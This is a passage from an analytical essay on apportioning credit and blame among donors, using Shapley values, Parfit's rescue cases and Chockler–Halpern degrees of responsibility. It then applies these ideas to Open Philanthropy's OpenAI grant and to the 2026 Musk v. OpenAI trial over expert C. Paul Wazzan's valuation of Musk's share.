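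The philosopher Toby Ord replied that this works when people are deciding together but fails when others have already committed. Suppose one of the two donors has already paid $1,000 towards the joint project. The other can now complete it and produce 15 units, or produce 10 elsewhere. A donor who compares Shapley values still chooses the 10, because their share of the joint project is only 7.5, and so produces 5 fewer units than they could have. Ord suggested using Shapley values only among people whose decisions are still open, and treating everyone else's decisions as fixed.

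David Manheim's *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* defends Sempere's approach with the example of three vaccine teams, each with an independent 50 percent chance of success. If each team counts only the chance that it succeeds while the other two fail, it values its work at 12.5 percent. The three values add up to 37.5 percent, although the chance of getting at least one vaccine is 87.5 percent. The Shapley value gives each team a third of that 87.5 percent, or about 29 percent. Manheim worries that if a vaccine is worth only three times what each team costs, all three teams may look like bad investments and get no funding.

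A commenter objected that 12.5 percent is correct only if the other two teams will certainly go ahead. If they are still deciding, each team has to estimate what the others will do, or ask them. The commenter also gave an example in which Shapley values lead too many teams to go ahead. A vaccine is worth 8 and each attempt costs 2. The expected net gain is 2 with either one or two teams, but falls to 1 with three. Each of the three teams still has a positive Shapley value of one third after costs, so all three go ahead, even though the third attempt costs 2 and adds only 1 in expected value. A defender of Shapley values could answer that the teams should compare them with what they could achieve elsewhere, but the teams would then still need good estimates of the alternatives.

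In another exchange, a critic argued that Shapley values are useful for assigning credit afterwards, such as when judging someone's track record, but that funders choosing what to support should model the counterfactuals better. The advocate of Shapley values conceded that they were the wrong tool for choosing and edited the post, but still thought this advice left out the problem of how to cooperate.

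The critic has the stronger argument for a decision like Open Philanthropy's in 2017. The money that Musk and others had already given was fixed, and the funder needed to know what OpenAI would do with and without $30 million more. Nobody is making that decision now, so someone dividing credit for OpenAI can use Shapley values, provided that the list of contributors is defensible. Sempere shows how much the list matters with an invented example in which a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that raise a state's vaccination rate from 30 to 35 percent. The charity spends 40 cents per vaccination credited to it if the government counts as one contributor, but $2.20 if the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary.

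### Donors who wait for each other

How donors expect to share the cost can also affect whether they give. *Donor coordination and the “giver's dilemma”* (2014), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives the example of Alice and Bob, who are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If either learns that the other will fill it, they can spend their own money on something else, so both have a reason to keep quiet and wait. GiveWell's ideal is for them to be honest with each other and pay half each.

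A donor privately told GiveWell's staff of a plan to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI should receive at most $6.3 million, while the donor favoured $8.3 million. If GiveWell counted the donor's gift towards its own target, it would direct $1 million of other people's money elsewhere, and SCI would still end up with $6.3 million. If the donor had said nothing until the end of the season, SCI would have received $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target halfway between these two totals, at $6.8 million.

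In this report's terms, the replacement rate for that gift was 100 percent if GiveWell used what it knew, zero if the donor kept the secret, and 50 percent under the compromise, even though the supply of money was the same in each case.

GiveWell also arranged for Good Ventures to announce its grants before the giving season, so that Good Ventures would not just fill whatever gaps smaller donors left. Committing to fill a fixed part of a gap is called *splitting*. According to notes published by Open Philanthropy (2016), the economist Nageeb Ali considered splitting a defensible solution, partly because the large donor moves first and the others can respond. But *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) points out that if this year's unfilled gap carries over, a small donor's gift leaves less for the large donor to pay next year, so the gift still replaces some of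 that donor's money, but later. *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* objects to treating other donors as opponents before they have done anything to deserve it.

Some donors do wait to see whether others will give enough, though. *Solving donation coordination problems* reports on prospective donors to a charity's appeal who were asked whether they were holding back in case it reached its goal without them. About half of those who answered said this had influenced them at least in part. People who had thought about the problem may have been more likely to answer, so the true share could be lower.

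In 2015, Musk promised to cover whatever others didn't provide, which gave all of OpenAI's other donors the same reason to give less. An evaluator who asks whether those donors would have replaced Open Philanthropy's money should also ask what they knew about one another's plans.

### Parfit against shares

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) against the idea that each person in a joint effort produces a share of the total. In Parfit's example, a hundred miners are trapped in a flooding shaft, and four people can save them by standing on a platform to raise a lift. Four people are already on their way, and you can either join them or save ten people elsewhere by yourself. If you join, your equal share is 20 lives, which is more than ten. But the other four can save all the miners without you, so joining them saves no additional miners and leaves the ten people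 elsewhere to die.

In his next case, only three others are available, and you could save 50 people elsewhere. Your share of the joint rescue is now 25 lives, so by the same reasoning you should go elsewhere, and without you the miners die. Parfit concluded that you should compare the outcomes of your possible actions. Each of the four rescuers then counts as saving a hundred lives by joining. He didn't object to this, since each of them does it with the others' help.

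Shapley values do better than equal shares here if the calculation includes what you could achieve elsewhere. In the flooding mine with a spare rescuer, your Shapley value is 28 lives if you leave to save the ten and 26 if you join. With no spare, it is 50 if you leave and 62.5 if you join. The higher value identifies the right choice in both cases, but Parfit's comparison gives the same answers with much less arithmetic.

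*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* applies Parfit's argument to charity, in reply to the philosopher Leif Wenar. In its example, you can either get someone to ask a friend to pull three children out of a pond, or buy a rope from a machine and pull out two yourself. If credit is divided equally among the people involved, you get credit for saving one child the first way and two the second, even though the first way saves one more child.

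Overdetermination is a harder problem for Parfit, because if we compare outcomes one person at a time, no one seems to be to blame. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed him, neither shooter changed the outcome. Parfit answered that an act that does no harm on its own can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. To exclude bystanders, he counted only the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

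Suppose Ruth, Saul and Tess funded a harmful lab that needed $70 million. The smallest group that could have stopped it is Ruth alone. Saul and Tess could also have stopped it together, but because they are a larger group, they seem to escape blame under Parfit's test. If the lab had needed $60 million, any two of the three could have stopped it, so there would be no single smallest group. Parfit noticed this difficulty in a version of his mine example with five people on the platform, and said the principle needed a further claim.

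Parfit made a related point about effects too small to notice. In his example, a thousand torturers each press a button that imperceptibly increases the pain of each of a thousand victims, and together they cause agony. Parfit thought each torturer acts as wrongly as someone who severely tortures a single victim. If enough funders each bring dangerous AI forward by a day or two, they are in a similar position. A grant's harm isn't excused just because it is small, though it may still be small compared with the good the grant does.

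### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a number for cases in which Parfit's principle gives only a group. They count how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on one person's act. If the smallest such number is k, the person's *degree of responsibility* is:

1 ÷ (k + 1)

In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one voter could change the result by switching, so each voter's degree of responsibility is one sixth. If the result is 6–5, any one of the winning voters could change it by switching, so each of them has a degree of 1.

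At $60 million, Ruth's gift becomes critical if either Saul or Tess withdraws. Because this takes one change, her degree is one half, and the same reasoning gives Saul and Tess one half each. At $70 million, Ruth's gift is already critical, but Saul's becomes critical only if Tess withdraws, and Tess's only if Saul withdraws.

| The lab needs | Counterfactual effects (Ruth, Saul, Tess) | Shapley values | Degrees of responsibility |
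|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million | 0, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| $70 million | 1, 0, 0 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |
| $100 million | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1, 1, 1 |

The degrees add up to 1.5, 2 and 3, so they can't be used to divide a sum of money. They are better suited to measuring how close each donor came to being decisive.

They also treat Victor more sensibly. Chockler and Halpern discuss Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if hers hadn't. Billy has no responsibility. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1 or one half, depending on whether the model allows the odd possibility that she doesn't throw and Billy misses despite his perfect aim. Like Billy, Victor gets zero, because he was ready to pay but didn't. The Shapley value gave him three quarters.

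People also tend to single out unusual events as causes. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, describes a refinement of the definition that allows for this. This tendency may partly explain why critics talk so much about Open Philanthropy's grant and so little about Microsoft's early discount on computing. Technology companies often help promising start-ups, but few people expect a charity worried about AI to fund a lab that is building it. The grant was therefore more surprising than the discount, which doesn't mean its effect was any larger.

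### What blame needs besides causation

Suppose the lab needed $100 million and turned out to be dangerous. Ruth gave to get a board seat from which she could restrain it. Saul gave to get rich and didn't care about the danger. Tess gave because she believed the lab's false assurance that it would only do safety research. All three have a counterfactual effect of 1, a Shapley value of one third and a degree of responsibility of 1, but hardly anyone would blame them equally.

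First, the funders differ in what they know. Chockler and Halpern define a person's *degree of blame* as the degree of responsibility they should have expected before acting, given certain beliefs. Suppose one rifle in a firing squad of ten has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman who had it is fully responsible for the death and the others are not responsible at all, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of one tenth. If Ruth thought that thresholds of $60 million, $70 million and $100 million were equally likely, her degree of blame is the average of her degrees of responsibility at those thresholds, which are one half, 1 and 1. That average is five sixths. For Saul and Tess, with the same beliefs, it is two thirds.

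These beliefs may be the ones the person held or the ones they should have held. A doctor who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for some patients may still be to blame if the danger is well documented. If Tess could have learned with one phone call that the lab's assurance was false, her ignorance excuses her less. Open Philanthropy knew in 2017 that most of OpenAI's work advanced the state of the art, but few people then foresaw anything like the race that followed ChatGPT.

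Chockler and Halpern deliberately defined degree of responsibility and degree of blame without considering a person's intentions or what else the person could have done, though they acknowledged that moral judgements need both. In their example, President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but judging whether he acted wrongly also requires considering his alternatives and where they might have led.

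Friedenberg and Halpern, whose work Open Philanthropy helped to fund, start from a definition that does include alternatives:

blame = d × (N − c) ÷ N

Here d is how much more likely the person thought the bad outcome was under the chosen act than under an alternative, and c is the extra cost of the alternative, or zero if it was cheaper. N is a number larger than any of the costs that determines how far cost excuses people. The calculation uses whichever alternative gives the highest result. Suppose a funder believes a grant will make a dangerous race two percentage points more likely. If it could have had the same influence on the lab's safety work at no extra cost by funding only that work, its blame is 0.02. If its only alternative was to give up the influence, and it valued the influence at half of N, its blame is 0.01.

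Overdetermination is a problem here too. If a hundred fishermen share a lake, and ten or more of them overfish, the fish will die out. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so he sees no harm in doing the same. The formula assigns each fisherman almost no blame, although together they destroyed the lake. Friedenberg and Halpern instead base the group's blame on how easily its members could have agreed to act differently, then divide that blame by Shapley value. Fishermen with no common language deserve little blame under this approach. OpenAI's early donors were few, rich and mostly acquainted, so they could probably have agreed on conditions for their money fairly easily. That makes "the others would have paid anyway" a weaker excuse for them than it would be for strangers.

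Some philosophers think a group's blame can't always be divided among its members. Friedenberg and Halpern cite David Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to a stew whose flavour comes from the combination, so that no ingredient has a definite share of it. Courts often avoid dividing blame in order to protect victims when some of the liable parties can't pay. Under *joint and several liability*, an injured person can recover the full damages from any one of those parties, who must then try to recover some of the money from the rest. Having to pay the full damages doesn't mean that a party was to blame for all the harm.

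None of these formulas includes intention. Most people would judge Ruth less harshly than Saul, even if both foresaw the same risk, because she hoped to reduce it. But her good intentions excuse her less if she had little reason to think the board seat would work.

### The same measure for credit and harm

Parfit judged both benefit and harm by whether people end up better or worse off than they would have been without the act. Funders will be tempted to count the benefits of their grants differently from the harms.

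Suppose the lab that needed $100 million does 90 units of good and 120 units of harm. Ruth can truthfully tell her supporters that the lab would not exist without her and, when the harm comes to light, that she was one of three necessary donors and her Shapley value is a third. If she combines the two statements, she takes credit for all 90 units of good and blame for only 40 units of harm, a net gain of 50, although either method applied to both the good and the harm would give her a net loss.

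| How Ruth counts | Good | Harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full counterfactual effect for both | 90 | 120 | −30 |
| One third of both | 30 | 40 | −10 |
| Full effect for the good, one third for the harm | 90 | 40 | +50 |

Her gift was a mistake in hindsight if she uses either measure throughout, and it looks good only if she mixes the two. She would be cheating in the same way if she counted Victor's part to reduce her share of the harm but ignored it when describing the lab's achievements.

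A funder can use the same measure for credit and blame and still claim different shares of each, because some of a grant's contributions can be easier to replace than others. Defenders of the OpenAI grant say that other donors would have supplied the money, so the grant hardly sped up AI, but that nobody else would have used a board seat to press for safety. This is consistent if they judge both effects against what would have happened without the grant, but not if they also credit the grant with safety research that the other donors' money would have paid for.

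The same standard must apply to both credit and blame. If a funder isn't blamed for the AI race because nobody could have foreseen it, the funder can't take credit for benefits that were just as unforeseeable. Likewise, critics who hold Open Philanthropy responsible for all the harm OpenAI has done since 2017, on the grounds that the lab needed every early dollar, must also credit the funder with all the good.

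## A court dispute over one donor's share of OpenAI's value

In 2026 a federal court in California nearly put a dollar value on one donor's contribution to OpenAI. Elon Musk had sued the company, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman two years earlier, claiming that they had taken his donations for a charity and then turned the charity into a business for their own profit. He also sued Microsoft for helping them. His lawyers hired a financial economist, C. Paul Wazzan, to estimate how much of OpenAI's value came from Musk's early support. Wazzan attributed 50 to 75 percent of the value of everything the non-profit owned to that support.

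Musk had given OpenAI $38 million. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *The Trial of the Century* (2026), he asked in January for between $65.50 billion and $109.43 billion from OpenAI and between $13.30 billion and $25.06 billion from Microsoft, or roughly $79 billion to $134 billion in total. The companies' lawyers complained that he wanted up to 2,900 times what he had given. That multiple is correct for the most he sought from OpenAI alone, but including Microsoft raises it to about 3,500.

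### How Wazzan got from $38 million to $134 billion

Musk asked for *disgorgement*, a remedy that makes wrongdoers give up what they gained, even if the victim lost much less. Wazzan therefore valued the defendants' gains. In a court filing, OpenAI (2026) described his calculation as a multiplication:

claimed gain = value of the for-profit company × the non-profit's share of it × Musk's share of the non-profit's value

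The low figure for OpenAI fits a company worth $500 billion, of which the non-profit owned 26.2 percent:

$500 billion × 0.262 × 0.5 = $65.5 billion

The high figure uses 75 percent and implies a stake worth about $146 billion instead of $131 billion. To calculate Microsoft's part, Wazzan applied the same two percentages to Microsoft's stake.

Musk's share was the difficult number, and Wazzan drew on four factors to estimate it:

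- Musk's share of the money OpenAI received before he left its board in February 2018. Wazzan called this seed funding and thought it mattered more than later gifts.
- The stake set out for Musk in a 2017 *cap table*, a list of who would own how much of a for-profit company that the founders were discussing.
- Musk's stake in xAI. Wazzan observed that Musk tends to own a large share of companies that he helps to found and takes an active part in.
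- Help other than money. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk accused of making up math to squeeze $134B from OpenAI* gives his time and his reputation as examples, and Wazzan also credited him with recruiting important staff.

### The companies' objections and Musk's replies

OpenAI and Microsoft asked the judge to exclude the 50 to 75 percent figure and everything Wazzan had calculated from it. Their joint filing of February 2026, *Defendants' Reply in Support of Motion to Exclude Opinions 3 Through 6*, sets out their objections and quotes Musk's answers.

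One complaint was that Wazzan hadn't explained why he chose these factors. Musk's lawyers said that Wazzan had used well-accepted principles of finance, but he had admitted under oath that this step of his method wasn't in any textbook. He had listed Musk's stakes in five companies and then used only the largest, in xAI. The lawyers replied that founding an AI start-up was more relevant than Musk's role at Tesla, an electric-car company. That is a fair reason to prefer xAI, but it doesn't explain how a stake in one company is relevant to donations to another. Wazzan also didn't know how much money Musk had put into xAI, which matters because a founder who supplies most of a company's capital will usually own most of it, whatever else he contributes.

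The cap table has a similar weakness. The founders never agreed on it, and it was based on Musk investing $100 million in the new company and becoming much more involved, neither of which happened. Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were to own less because they were putting in less. Musk's lawyers answered that Brockman and Sutskever had proposed the table themselves, and that it also included planned investments by the other founders. The second answer helps the companies, because it means the percentages reflected what everyone planned to pay later, whereas Wazzan was valuing what Musk had already given.

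The companies also argued that nobody could reproduce the range, because Wazzan never weighted the factors. He said all of the 50 to 75 percent came from Musk's donations. When asked whether Musk's other help therefore counted for nothing, he replied, "All of it is attributed to all of it. I haven't parsed it out."

Musk's share depends heavily on the weights given to money and other help. For example, suppose he supplied 60 percent of the early money and 20 percent of the other early help. His share would be 40 percent if the two counted equally, and 56 percent if money counted for nine-tenths. Musk's lawyers said that the factors were distinct but "mutually reinforcing", and that the companies' own experts had offered no way to quantify non-monetary help. The difficulty of measuring such help, which the argument over Open Philanthropy's board seat also shows, is a reason to give a wider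 range than 50 to 75 percent, or no range at all.

Wazzan had written that it was necessary to compare Musk's contributions with other people's. But he calculated no percentage for Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, the other donors or the staff, and said that they "would reside in the piece that's left over". That left 25 to 50 percent of the non-profit's value for all of them. He credited Musk with recruiting Sutskever and another researcher, Durk Kingma, but when questioned he didn't know who Kingma was.

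Musk's lawyers replied that the first factor inherently compares donors, which is true, but it compares only their money. They also said that Wazzan had accounted for employees by separating their stake in the company from the non-profit's. That separation leaves out the work staff did before the for-profit arm existed, which Wazzan agreed had added value.

The companies' last general objection was that Wazzan ignored causation. He treated all the defendants' gains from the for-profit arm as wrongful, without tracing any of them to a wrongful act. He said he didn't need to analyse how Microsoft's conduct had led to its gains, because he had assumed that Microsoft was liable. Musk's lawyers argued that a company that helps with a wrong is liable for what it gains from that wrong. Microsoft answered that it was liable only for what its own help had contributed to, and that adding its gains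 to OpenAI's counted some of them twice.

### The order and the verdict

At a hearing in March, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said she found the report "not particularly persuasive", according to Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk's Ketamine Use Can't Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial*. She admitted the testimony anyway. In her order of 25 March, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), she explained that she had to decide whether the method was too unreliable to use as evidence, not whether she agreed with it.

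She found that Wazzan had adequately explained why each factor was relevant, using financial literature and his own experience of investing in start-ups. She did not object to the lack of an accepted method, because Silicon Valley start-ups are unusual things to value and the facts of the case were fairly new. Any cherry-picking of factors would affect how much weight his testimony deserved, and the companies could raise it at trial. She also thought his report contradicted the claim that he had failed to compare Musk with other contributors. She held that a damages expert may assume that the defendants are liable and that other witnesses will prove what caused the gains. She left the question of double counting until after the trial.

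Three weeks before the trial, Musk (2026), in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, promised to seek nothing for himself and instead asked the court to return all the gains to OpenAI's non-profit. OpenAI objected that this didn't fit Wazzan's calculation. He had testified that all the OpenAI gains he measured belonged to the non-profit, so on his figures the non-profit would have been paying itself.

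The court never ruled on the percentage. According to Local News Matters, the judge had split the trial so that a jury would first advise her on whether the defendants were liable, and she alone would then decide what they owed. On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the verdict interrupted a hearing on remedies. The judge accepted the verdict and immediately dismissed the claims.

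Musk said he would appeal to the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). News outlets don't appear to have reported a filed appeal or later ruling by early December. Even if he won an appeal over the deadline, a court would have to find OpenAI liable before it had reason to consider Wazzan's range. Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Weighs in on a Possible Appeal by Elon Musk* quotes Ghosh as unsure whether the courts will ever reach the substance of the case.

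### What would OpenAI have been without Musk's money?

The judge could let Wazzan assume causation because other witnesses were supposed to prove it. Someone estimating what a grant changed can't assume causation, because that is what they are trying to estimate.

Wazzan divided the non-profit's present value among its contributors. A counterfactual estimate would compare that value with what the non-profit would own if Musk had given nothing. The next table makes this comparison for a $131 billion stake, assuming for simplicity that without Musk the stake would be worth either the same amount or nothing. The probabilities are illustrative.

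| Chance of the same success without Musk's gifts | Expected effect of the gifts | Share of the non-profit's value |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $131 billion | 100% |
| 25% | $98 billion | 75% |
| 50% | $65.5 billion | 50% |
| 90% | $13 billion | 10% |
| 100% | $0 | 0% |

Wazzan's range is therefore a correct estimate of what the gifts changed only if OpenAI had a 25 to 50 percent chance of doing as well without them. That could be right for a lab that depended so heavily on one donor in its first year. But other rich people had backed OpenAI from the start, and Wazzan did not estimate what they would have done if Musk had stayed away.

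OpenAI's account doesn't provide the missing estimate either. In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) wrote that Musk had nothing to do with ChatGPT and that he declared when he quit that the lab would fail without him. This shows that OpenAI could survive his departure in 2018, after it had spent his money, but not whether it could have got through 2016 without that money.

Two of Wazzan's factors, the cap table and the xAI stake, measure ownership, which is a poor guide to a contributor's effect. An investor who buys 3 percent of a company has almost no effect if ten others would have paid the same price. Yudkowsky may have had a large effect by introducing DeepMind's founders to Thiel, though he bought no shares. A Shapley value would also divide the total, but to calculate one Wazzan would have had to estimate what each group of contributors could have achieved without the rest.

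### Applying the first factor to Open Philanthropy

Wazzan's first factor, the share of early money, is the easiest to apply to another donor. The calculations here are illustrative. If Musk's $38 million was 60 percent of OpenAI's early gifts, the total was about $63 million. One $10 million instalment from Open Philanthropy would then be 16 percent of it:

$38 million ÷ 0.6 ≈ $63 million

$10 million ÷ $63 million ≈ 16%

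However, Musk paid almost $10 million of his $38 million as rent after he left the board, when Wazzan's period had already ended. That leaves about $28 million within the period, which is 60 percent of the $47 million in revenue that OpenAI's tax filings show for 2016 and 2017 together. With $47 million as the total, Open Philanthropy's instalment rises to 21 percent.

The answer also depends on when the period ends. The next table assumes that Open Philanthropy paid one instalment a year from 2017 and that Musk paid his later rent at a steady rate.

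| Money counted up to | Total | Musk's share | Open Philanthropy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2017 | $47 million | 60% | 21% |
| End of 2018 | $97 million | 32% | 21% |
| End of 2020 | $133 million | 29% | 23% |
| End of 2020, with Microsoft's first $1 billion | $1,133 million | 3.4% | 2.6% |

Moving the cut-off from the end of 2017 to the end of 2020 halves Musk's share of the gifts and hardly affects Open Philanthropy's. Wazzan's choice of date helped his client much more than a later one would have. He defended it by saying that early money mattered more than money that arrived once OpenAI was established. When the companies' lawyers asked when OpenAI became established, he said it was "sort of a continuum". Studies of follow-on funding give some reason to think that early money can do more per dollar, but they give no reason to choose February 2018 in particular.

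Another problem with ending the period on the day a donor leaves is that each donor would have a different period, so their shares might not add up to 100 percent.

A donor's share can also depend on a few weeks' difference in when it paid, which OpenAI's researchers would barely have noticed. If Open Philanthropy was the unnamed donor of $20 million in 2018 and paid in January, it had supplied $30 million of about $67 million by the time Musk left, or 45 percent. If it paid in March, after he left, its share at his departure was 21 percent.

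Whatever the date, these shares don't account for replacement. If other donors would have replaced 80 percent of the 2017 instalment, as guessed earlier, it added a net amount of only about 4 percent of the $47 million. Using Wazzan's other steps, a 21 percent share comes to about $28 billion of OpenAI's value, and Open Philanthropy would get the same credit even if other donors would have replaced the whole instalment.

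### Profits and the pace of AI

Much of the companies' criticism of Wazzan applies equally to people who make claims about acceleration. They too need to weigh other people's contributions, and to choose the period before seeing which one gives the answer they want. Greenblatt's guess about OpenAI's effective altruist staff is no easier to reproduce than Wazzan's range, though he offered it in an online discussion, not in support of a claim for $134 billion.

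The dollar figures can't be converted into time, because they depend on OpenAI's price. By the end of the trial the company was worth about $852 billion, and Law360 put the non-profit's stake at roughly $200 billion. Applying Wazzan's percentages to that stake would credit Musk with $100 billion to $150 billion, tens of billions more than in January. Michigan Public reported that up to $150 billion was at stake, while SiliconANGLE (2026) gave a figure of $180 billion. Neither Musk's gifts nor any speed-up they caused years earlier had changed in those four months.

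A company's value and its effect on the pace of AI can even move in opposite directions. OpenAI could speed up the field by publishing a method that every other lab copies, and may lose its lead as a result. Winning customers from Google would make its shares worth more but might not advance the field. Investors also pay for profits they expect many years from now, and those expectations are weak evidence of how quickly researchers made progress in 2018.

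Disgorgement also requires a wrong. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk gave his money without conditions, which would have defeated his claim but has no bearing on how the money affected the lab. A donor whose grant brought AI forward by a year would have no claim if the lab had kept its promises, while a donor whose money changed nothing could still have a good claim if the lab misused it.

The trial produced little evidence about whether OpenAI had made AI more dangerous, because the judge repeatedly stopped both sides from presenting it. She told the lawyers that a federal court might one day hear a case about AI damaging humanity, but that this was not that case. When jurors asked questions about AI safety, she didn't let the lawyers answer.
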